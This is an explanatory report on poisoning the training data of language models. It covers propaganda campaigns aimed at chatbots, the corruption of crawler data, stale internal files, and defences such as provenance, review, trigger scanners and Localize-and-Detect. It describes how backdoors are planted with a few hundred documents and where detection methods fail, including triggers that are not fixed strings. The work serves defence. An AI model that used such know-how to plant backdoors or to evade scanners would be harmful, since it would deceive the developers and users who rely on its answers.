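The best-known campaign to influence language models through public text is a group of about 150 websites called the Pravda network. The sites do no original reporting and instead republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* puts their 2024 output at more than 3.6 million articles. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, concluded that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers. The project called this tactic "LLM grooming".

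In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims from the Pravda network. It reported that the chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of answers. They debunked the claims in 48%, according to Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives*, and did neither in the remaining 19%.

The Alliance for Securing Democracy states that the network's articles enter the training data of major chatbots. Some probably do, given how many there are, but NewsGuard's result doesn't show that they do. A chatbot that searches the web can repeat an article it has just found, and the answer looks the same whether the claim came from the search or the weights.

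Timing can sometimes show whether a chatbot learned a false claim in training or found it through live search. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who invented a hot-dog-eating championship on his personal website and ranked himself first. Leading chatbots were repeating the story in less than 24 hours. That is much too fast for a normal update cycle, so despite the title, the chatbots almost certainly found the page through live search.

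*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, reports a more transparent audit. On 22 April 2025, the researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They asked from two cities, using four separate instances of each chatbot in each city, which gives 416 answers (13 × 4 × 2 × 4).

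Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. Most of the answers with links cast doubt on the claim, but about ten presented it as one side of a disagreement between sources. The links appeared only for certain kinds of question:

| Questions | Answers | Answers linking to Pravda |
|---|---|---|
| Five taken from NewsGuard's audit | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Five on obscure claims from Pravda articles | 160 | 20 (13%) |
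| Three on claims that major media had widely debunked | 96 | 0 |

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the links to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little. If almost nobody else has written about a supposed laboratory in Armenia, a search will return the Pravda article. They argue that successful grooming would have produced links across all kinds of questions. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for using obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers that mentioned a claim only to flag it as disinformation.

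Their explanation is convincing for the links, which almost certainly came from live search. It is less informative about training, because a model that had learned a false claim in training could repeat it without linking to anything. Only four of the study's 21 false answers used a Pravda link as support. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21, while nearly all the links came from Copilot.

The other 17 false answers could have come from other websites, from training or from guesswork. Alyukov and colleagues think guesswork is unlikely to be the main cause, because several chatbots gave false answers to the same questions. But chatbots trained on much the same web text might also get the same questions wrong. The team used the ordinary web versions of the chatbots and reports no test with search turned off.

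Data voids and poisoning are also compatible. If false statements compete with true ones in training, planted text should work best on subjects that few reliable sources cover. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target such subjects, but doubt that this one does, because it republishes pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject.

A better test would turn search off and compare two versions of a model, one trained before a false claim first appeared and one trained after. If only the later version repeated the claim, training would be the likely source. Even then, the model might have learned the claim from the state media outlet that Pravda copied.

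Later evidence is limited. In an informal retest, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) found no Pravda links, and ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of the false claims that NewsGuard had used. EUvsDisinfo, a European Union project on Russian disinformation, reports that Wikipedia articles have cited sources from the Pravda network. Developers commonly train models on Wikipedia, so false claims could plausibly enter a model's weights this way, but the citations don't show that any model has learned one.

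### Poison Fountain

Other campaigners want to make models worse at everything. Poison Fountain, launched in January 2026, asks website owners to add links that lead AI companies' crawlers to corrupted text, according to Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*, a summary of a report in The Register. Futurism repeats a claim by The Register's source that the project's members work for major US AI companies.

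Nobody appears to have shown that Poison Fountain has affected any model. The experiments on general damage suggest that its organisers would need to supply a noticeable share of the training text, unlike an attacker planting a simple backdoor. If a developer trains on 10 trillion tokens, the project would need to get 10 billion tokens past the developer's filters to make up 0.1% of the total. That is 10 million pages of 1,000 tokens each. Outsiders would also struggle to measure any effect, because they can't compare the released model with one trained on the same data without the corrupted pages.

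Poison Fountain is part of a wider movement, driven partly by artists and authors who object to companies training AI on their work. TechRadar sympathises with the frustration but argues that adding more false information to the web is unlikely to be a long-term solution. A smaller organisation that scrapes public pages for its own training could also collect text that campaigners meant for OpenAI or Google. Its filters are probably weaker, and a few thousand corrupted pages would make up a larger share of its data.

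### Stale files

Organisations may be damaging their own models more than attackers are. Lee told CSO Online that companies draw on old SharePoint folders, email archives, outdated manuals and conflicting databases, then expect reliable answers. He calls this pollution. Gary McGraw, founder of the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, says the difference between pollution and poisoning "is simply intent".

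Old files can outnumber current ones without anyone intending it. Suppose the pump manufacturer has revised a manual five times and its shared drive still holds all six versions. If the latest revision changed the service interval from eighteen months to twelve, five of the six manuals give the wrong figure. Software that removes exact duplicates would keep all six, because each version differs slightly. An attacker would have to plant five false manuals alongside one correct one to reach the same proportion, and someone might ask where they came from.

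As with planted pages, six manuals may be too few for the model to learn either figure. But old prices, procedures and product names can appear in thousands of tickets and emails, and the firm will train on them again each quarter until somebody removes them.

McGraw also warns of "recursive pollution", in which a model's mistakes end up in the data used to train later models. If an AI agent at the pump manufacturer copied the old interval into new documents, those documents would have recent dates, so a rule that excluded old files from training would not exclude them.

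CSO Online bases all this on the experience of security specialists. It names no company whose model went wrong and measures no effect. The specialists also don't consistently distinguish training from retrieval, and in most companies stale files probably reach the model through retrieval. Still, the claim is plausible, since the problem needs no attacker and most large organisations have old files.

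### Reading the silence

The lack of confirmed cases would be reassuring if attacks usually came to light. For a case to become public, somebody has to attack an organisation that trains on its documents, the attack has to work, the organisation has to trace the bad behaviour to a planted document, and then it has to tell people. The expected number of public cases per year is therefore

organisations that train × share attacked × share of attacks that work × share traced × share disclosed

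Suppose that 1,000 organisations train on their own documents, attackers target 2% of them each year, and 20% of the attacks work. If victims trace 10% of those and disclose a quarter of what they trace, the result is 0.1 public cases a year, or 0.3 in three years. If cases occur independently, the chance of seeing none is e^(−m), where m is the expected number. All these inputs are invented, but changing them shows which possibilities the silence counts against:

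| Organisations attacked each year | Successful attacks traced | Expected public cases in three years | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 20% | 10% | 3 | 5% |
| 2% | 100% | 3 | 5% |

Under these assumptions, three years without a case would be quite normal if attacks were rare and victims seldom traced them, but surprising if attackers targeted a fifth of organisations every year or if organisations traced every successful attack.

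Organisations probably trace few poisoning attacks to their source. To do so, an organisation would need to suspect the training data, have kept the snapshot, and know who wrote each document. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike compares the problem to a house where one pipe leaks into several rooms and the owner assumes there are several leaks. Organisations have even less reason to investigate failed attacks. Staff who find and correct a false page will probably treat it as a mistake, and its author can say that it was one.

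The companies that tried to plant recommendations in assistants' memory were willing to manipulate AI systems when it was easy and had an obvious commercial use. Microsoft could see these attempts because they came from outside, but nobody has a similar view of thousands of private wikis. Still, the attempts suggest that attackers are currently more interested in methods that don't depend on someone else's training run.

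The biggest obstacle to learning about such attacks may be that firms don't disclose them. Tay failed in public, and McAfee had no reason to hide what strangers had uploaded to VirusTotal. But if a firm caught an employee planting false service intervals, disclosing it would mean admitting that its assistant had been giving dangerous advice, possibly for months. The firm might prefer to dismiss the employee, retrain the model and say nothing.

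## What can stop a poisoned document or a poisoned model?

It is easiest to stop a poisoned document before training. Deleting a page from a snapshot takes seconds, while removing its effect from a model's weights may take a whole new training run.

### Recording who wrote each document

The US National Security Agency wrote the guidance sheet *AI Data Security* (2025) with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The sheet recommends keeping provenance in a ledger that people can add to but can't alter, and having whoever revises a document sign the revision cryptographically. It also recommends checking the database's certificate before each training run and, if the check fails, aborting the run and looking for what changed.

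These measures work well against an intruder who alters the snapshot on the server without going through the wiki. They don't stop an employee who writes a false page under their own name, because the signature is genuine. Someone using a stolen account may also be able to sign as its owner. The same sheet recommends content credentials, which are signed details of a file's origin, but quotes a caution that they don't show whether the content is true.

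Provenance records are more useful after the firm has found one false page, because the firm can then look up everything else that page's author wrote. For pages written by AI agents, this works only if the records also list what the agent read.

If fewer people could edit the wiki, there would be fewer potential attackers but also fewer people to correct mistakes. A firm can instead be selective about what it trains on. The pump manufacturer could drop the text customers wrote in its support tickets, which makes up only 3 million of its 50 million tokens (6%). Leaving out supplier manuals would remove another 10 million (20%), including much of what the firm wants the model to know.

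### Reviewing what has changed

Most of the firm's 100,000 documents stay the same from one quarter to the next, so reviewers only need to read the differences between two snapshots. Suppose that, apart from tickets, 1,500 documents are new or changed. Reading them at three minutes each takes 75 hours. At $40 an hour, the review costs $3,000, about 27 times what the firm spends on computing for the training run.

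If a reviewer has a chance c of recognising each planted page, the chance that all n of them get through is

(1 − c)ⁿ

If c is only 5%, 250 planted pages would all pass review about three times in a million, but three altered pages would all pass 86% of the time. The formula is optimistic because it treats every page as a separate chance to catch the attack, and pages written in the same way may all fool the same reviewer. Even so, review is much better at stopping an attack that needs hundreds of pages than one that changes a few numbers.

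A waiting period helps against an employee who knows the snapshot date. The NSA sheet repeats the advice of Carlini and colleagues to randomise or delay Wikipedia's snapshots. The pump manufacturer could leave out any page edited in the previous two weeks. A false page would then have to stay up, in view of colleagues, for two weeks instead of one day. Staff would need a way to approve urgent corrections by hand, or the rule would delay those too. The sheet notes that such measures depend on trusted people who can recognise a malicious edit.

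### Limiting how much one person can contribute

A firm might also limit how much of the snapshot any one person can write. But a percentage limit allows more poisoned text as the dataset grows, while the attacker may need no more than before. At the pump manufacturer, a 1% limit would allow 1,000 documents, four times the 250 that planted a simple backdoor in every model Souly and colleagues pre-trained. In Thomson's training set, 1% is 2 billion tokens, nearly 4,800 times the combined length of those 250 documents.

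The limit should therefore be a number of documents, such as 50 new ones per author each quarter. A technical writer may have good reason to exceed it, so the extra documents should be reviewed more closely rather than rejected automatically. But this limit only slows a patient attacker. Old pages remain in the knowledge base, so an employee who adds 50 a quarter has 250 in the fifth snapshot, even if the firm restarts from the original model every time. Counting everything an author has written would reveal this, but it would also flag long-serving staff who have written thousands of honest pages.

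The NSA sheet suggests adding clean data to outnumber poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. This is reasonable advice for false facts if the new text states the true version, but poor advice for backdoors. More clean data made little difference in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, and Clarke and colleagues later found cases where it made a backdoor much stronger.

### Duplicates, outliers and plausible lies

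The NSA sheet recommends looking for near-duplicates as well as exact copies. Removing them could reduce the pump manufacturer's six versions of a manual to one, provided the software keeps the newest, but it won't remove 250 separately written pages about different subjects.

Quality filters and software that looks for statistically unusual documents can remove gibberish or endlessly repeated text. A plausible false statement is much harder to catch. "Service this pump every eighteen months" differs from the true sentence by one word, and the two are so similar in style and length that a filter that rejected the false one on those grounds would reject the true one too. The NIST (2025) taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues warns that detecting poisoned data in a large training set may be very difficult. The NSA sheet calls web-scale filtering "a best-effort endeavor" and says that prescribing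 exact methods is impractical.

Software can recognise a false interval only if it has something to compare it with. For text and images scraped from the web, the NSA sheet suggests checking whether sources agree, for example by trusting an image's caption only if the two appear together on many websites. Inside a firm, this could do more harm than good. The true interval for the discontinued pump appears on three pages, so a rule that required ten would discard it, and a majority vote would choose the false interval if an attacker added 27 pages stating it.

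Without an independent database like the medical one that Alber and colleagues used, the most practical reference is the last snapshot that staff approved. Software could find every number attached to a product name and list those that have changed since that snapshot. It could then send the changes to an engineer, because it couldn't distinguish a correction from sabotage.

The sheet also suggests combining several different models, because poisoned data may affect only some of them. The pump manufacturer could divide its documents among three models. Training them would cost about as much as training one, but it would have to run all three to answer each question. Rare facts are again a problem, because if all three pages about the discontinued pump went to the same model, the other two would outvote it.

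### Comparing the new model with the old one

After training, the firm can put the same questions to the new model and the old one, and examine every answer that differs. Suppose it asks 2,000 questions and 60 answers have changed. If approved changes to the documents explain 55 of them, staff have five to investigate. This can catch general damage and any false fact that the questions cover, so the list should include the questions that would be most dangerous to answer wrongly. Engineers should also check the old model's answers once, because if both models are poisoned, they may give the same false answer.

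Recording probabilities as well as answers can help detect poisoning before the answers change. The models that Churina and colleagues trained kept preferring the true answer for long stretches and then switched quickly. If a model's preference for "twelve months" has weakened sharply since last quarter, something in the snapshot may be undermining that answer, even though the model still answers correctly.

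Neither check is likely to find a backdoor, because the model gives normal answers unless the trigger is present. If one question in a million contains the trigger by chance, a test of 10,000 questions has about a 1% chance of including it. Testers can't try every possible trigger either. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, note that modern language models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens. Even 32,000 tokens give about 33 trillion possible three-token sequences, which would take over 1,000 years to try at a thousand tests a second. The tester would also need to recognise the bad behaviour when it appeared.

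### Microsoft's scanner for hidden triggers

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that doesn't need to know the trigger or the behaviour. It narrows the search by getting the model to reveal pieces of its own training data:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings for picking tokens. Backdoored models often reproduce the poisoned examples from their training, including the trigger.
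2. It collects the fragments of text that recur most often in the results.
3. It places each fragment before a few ordinary questions, scores the effect on the model, and keeps the ten best candidates.
4. It asks more questions with and without each candidate, and flags the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

The score in the third step combines three signs. When the trigger is present, the rest of the prompt draws little on the trigger's tokens, as if the model were processing them separately. The output also moves away from what the model would otherwise have written. The remaining sign is a fall in entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token:

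entropy = −Σ p log p

Eight equally likely tokens give an entropy of about 2.1. If one token has a probability of 99% and another has 1%, the entropy is about 0.06. A backdoor that always produces the same sentence makes the output almost this predictable.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also found five of six backdoors that made a model write insecure code. For one of those five, the phrase it recovered didn't resemble the true trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Because only 13 clean models were tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21% (the upper end of a 95% confidence range).

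All these models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, and had learned their backdoors through supervised fine-tuning. Nobody appears to have tested the scanner on a backdoor learned from a few hundred plain documents in continued pre-training, which the model might memorise less firmly. Later clean training could also make a backdoor harder to detect. A fragment of the trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, which helps the scanner, but Souly and colleagues found that their model soon stopped responding to text that only resembled the trigger.

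Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner as one of several defences. The scanner needs the model's weights, so it can't examine a model that a company can only reach over the internet. The pump manufacturer could run it on its open-weight model before and after training.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested two earlier scanners and found that both caught fewer backdoors than the original papers had claimed. Microsoft's scanner has the same problem with unfamiliar backdoors. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose cue was a topic rather than a fixed string. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor. This tested only the idea behind the scanner's first step, but it suggests that this kind of cue may be harder to extract from a model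 than a fixed string.

### Localize-and-Detect

The PoisonForge attacks make a model mention a chosen name or term whenever it does a particular kind of task, such as writing a short poem, so there is no hidden phrase to find. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) describes a way to look for such poisoning. It assumes the attacker can add prompt-and-answer pairs to a fine-tuning set but can't change the weights or the training process. The auditor can query both the fine-tuned model and the original and see next-token probabilities, but doesn't have the training data. The auditor also has a list of 141 tasks, and the method assumes that the poisoned one is on it.

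The first stage looks for tasks on which fine-tuning has changed the model most. The original model continues each prompt for up to 64 tokens, and both models then calculate what should come next at each point. If p is one model's set of probabilities, q is the other's and m is the average of the two, the difference between them is

D = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m)

where KL(p ‖ m) is the sum of p log(p / m) over all tokens. D is zero when the models agree completely, and can't exceed about 0.69. If one model gives two possible tokens 90% and 10% while the other gives them 50% each, D is about 0.10.

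A large difference may only mean that fine-tuning worked, so the second stage examines what the model writes. It collects 90 answers from each model on each of the three most changed tasks and looks for words or phrases that the original model never uses. If one of them appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers, the method reports poisoning.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on 216 poisoned models, each fine-tuned on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. They also tried Microsoft's scanner on some models of the same kind and on four models with ordinary triggers.

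| Method and tester | Kind of poisoning | Poisoned models identified | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner, tested by Bullwinkel and colleagues | Trigger with a fixed output | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
| Microsoft's scanner, tested by Sun and colleagues | Trigger | 2 of 4 | 0 of 8 |
| Microsoft's scanner, tested by Sun and colleagues | One task, no trigger | 0 of 18 | 0 of 8 |
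| Localize-and-Detect on Llama-3.1-8B | One task, no trigger | 56 of 108 | 0 of 8 |
| Localize-and-Detect on Qwen2.5-7B | One task, no trigger | 61 of 108 | 1 of 9 |

For Localize-and-Detect, a poisoned model counts as identified only if the method also names the right task. The method identified about half of the poisoned models, but many of the attacks had largely failed. On 53 of the Llama models, the planted content appeared in at least 60% of answers to the target task, and the method identified 45 of these (85%). It identified only 11 of the other 55. The method would probably miss an attack that worked 40% of the time, which could still do harm.

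The results also depended on the auditor's list of tasks. When Sun and colleagues removed the poisoned task from the list, the method classified 100 of the 108 Llama models as clean. When they reworded the prompts, it identified 34 models instead of 55, partly because the attacks themselves worked less well. Checking all 141 tasks, instead of only the three that had changed most, wrongly flagged 21 of 30 clean models. An attack designed to be hard to detect also got past the second stage.

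With the normal settings, the method flagged one of the 30 clean models. At that rate, a firm that tested four models a year would get a false alarm about every seven and a half years. A real firm would probably get them more often, because the recurring false alarms came from ordinary words that clean fine-tuning had introduced. Firms fine-tune models so that they will use product names and phrases the original didn't know. Comparing the new model with last quarter's instead of the original should reduce this problem, but it would hide any poison that was already there last quarter. Sun and colleagues tested neither that comparison nor continued pre-training on plain documents.

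### Looking inside the model

Having a model's weights doesn't necessarily make poisoning easier to find. When Sun and colleagues compared the internal activity of the original and fine-tuned models, the poisoned task was among the three most changed in only 25 to 29 of the 108 Llama models, depending on the measure. When they compared next-token probabilities, it was among the top three in 73 models. Measures that also compared against clean fine-tuned models found the task every time, but the best of them ranked it just as high when the fine-tuning had been clean.

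*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied a backdoor that made models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters switch language. Some internal features responded reliably to the trigger, but switching most of them off didn't stop the behaviour. Other features, in the main stream of information passed between layers, could suppress it. A defender who finds the part of a model that responds to a trigger may therefore still not know how to disable the backdoor. The researchers also knew the trigger, which a firm normally wouldn't.

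### Tracing a bad answer to its source

If the assistant gives the wrong service interval, the simplest way to find the source is to search the snapshot for the false figure. This works only if the firm has kept the snapshot. If software rewrote the documents for training, the firm also needs a record of which page each rewritten text came from.

A strange behaviour is harder to trace, because the poisoned pages may not describe it explicitly. The most direct test is to remove some documents, retrain and see whether the behaviour disappears. This would be far too expensive for a large developer, but each run costs the pump manufacturer only about $113 in computing. The manufacturer could leave out tickets in one run, supplier manuals in the next and recent wiki pages in another. Splitting the documents in half at random would work less well, because each half would contain only about 125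 of the 250 poisoned pages, which might be too few to produce the backdoor.

*Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 studies, lists tracing data, proving that a model has forgotten something and updating models securely among the areas that need more research. Machine unlearning is meant to remove the effect of particular records from a finished model. NIST divides the methods into exact ones, which retrain the model from the beginning or from a saved version, and approximate ones, which adjust the weights directly. If a firm can retrain its model cheaply, an approximate method saves little and leaves doubt about whether the records' effect is gone.

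### After release

A staged rollout gives a new model to a small group before everyone else. It is useful for spotting general damage but not rare faults. Suppose the pump manufacturer's staff ask about the discontinued pump ten times a quarter. If 5% of them use the new model for two weeks, the expected number of such questions is

10 × 0.05 × 14/91 ≈ 0.08

So the false interval would probably go unnoticed until the full release. During those two weeks, the firm could learn more by running both models on everyone's questions, showing staff only the old model's answers, and checking where the models disagree.

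Monitoring has to continue after that, but the usual warning signs don't work well for this kind of attack. The NSA sheet suggests that slow changes in performance probably come from shifts in the incoming data, while sudden ones are more likely to be an attack. But legitimate changes are also sudden at a firm that replaces its model every quarter. A backdoor causes no change in performance until somebody uses the trigger.

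Because tests won't catch all poisoning, NIST also advises developers to treat the model as an untrusted part of the system and limit the harm its output can do. For instance, an assistant that can't send files outside the company can't leak them that way, whatever it has learned. A person could approve an agent's commands before it runs them. These limits don't correct a false service interval in an answer, but showing the relevant manual page beside the answer might.

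If a fault appears, the firm may be able to return to an earlier model within minutes, provided that it kept one and can still run it. It is harder to know which version is clean. If the firm trains each new version from the previous one, the poison may have entered several quarters ago, in which case returning to last quarter's version won't remove it. It is safer to delete the bad documents and retrain from the original open-weight model. For the pump manufacturer, the computing is cheap, but training and testing take another three weeks. Thomson's final run also took three weeks and cost up to $450,000.

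Retraining from the original model won't help if somebody poisoned it before the firm downloaded it. The NSA sheet recommends asking suppliers to certify that their training data contained no known compromised material. Such a certificate is worth having, but it doesn't cover poison the supplier never found.

### One quarter at the pump manufacturer

No one of these defences is likely to be enough. Li and colleagues tested defences against attacks made at different points in fine-tuning, and found that a defence designed for one point rarely worked against attacks from another. Suppose the pump manufacturer therefore combines several:

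- It drops customers' text from tickets and leaves out pages edited in the previous two weeks.
- A reviewer reads the 1,500 new or changed documents, with a closer look at any author who has added more than 50.
- Software lists every changed number for an engineer to check.
- The firm retrains from the original model, compares the answers to 2,000 questions and runs both kinds of scan.
- It gives the model to 40 staff for two weeks before releasing it to all 800.

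| Attack | What is most likely to stop it | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| An employee adds 250 pages to plant a backdoor | The limit per author, since these would be one in seven of the pages under review | The same attack spread over five quarters |
| An employee changes the service interval on all three pages | The list of changed numbers | A false change that the engineer believes |
| A customer makes a false claim in support tickets | Dropping customers' text | Claims that a support agent or AI agent repeats |
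| A supplier sends a manual with a false figure | Possibly nothing before release, though provenance helps afterwards | Most such figures, if nobody at the firm knows the right one |
| Somebody poisoned the open-weight model before the firm downloaded it | The scan for triggers, and limits on what the assistant can do | Cues that are not fixed phrases, and harm within those limits |

The combination works best against an attacker who needs to add many documents quickly, as in most backdoor experiments, and worst against a few plausible statements from a source the firm has to trust. Three altered pages may be too few for a model to learn from, but a supplier could repeat a false figure throughout a long manual, and the firm could repeat it further when it rewrites the manual.

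The extra work delays the release by two weeks and adds at least $3,000 in staff time each quarter. The firm would benefit from much of this work even without an attacker, because the same checks catch outdated manuals and honest mistakes.

### Advice and legal duties

Most official publications on data poisoning are advisory. The NSA sheet is guidance for organisations that use AI, particularly US government agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. NIST describes its taxonomy as "voluntary guidance".

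OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, lists *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* among the ten main risks for applications built on language models. The list has no legal force. According to a Japanese translation of the entry, OWASP counts manipulating embedding data as data poisoning, along with manipulating pre-training and fine-tuning data. Embeddings are the lists of numbers that a retrieval system uses to find documents. A company that follows this definition might therefore report an attack on retrieval as data poisoning, which could be one reason surveys find so many cases.

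Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act applies only to systems that the act classes as high-risk, such as those used to select job applicants or as safety components in certain products. These systems must withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of training data or pre-trained components. Developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release must also reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. The article doesn't prescribe particular methods, such as signed revisions or limits per author.

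These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules. An assistant that only answers staff questions about pump manuals would probably not be high-risk, so Article 15 would not oblige the pump manufacturer to adopt any of these controls.
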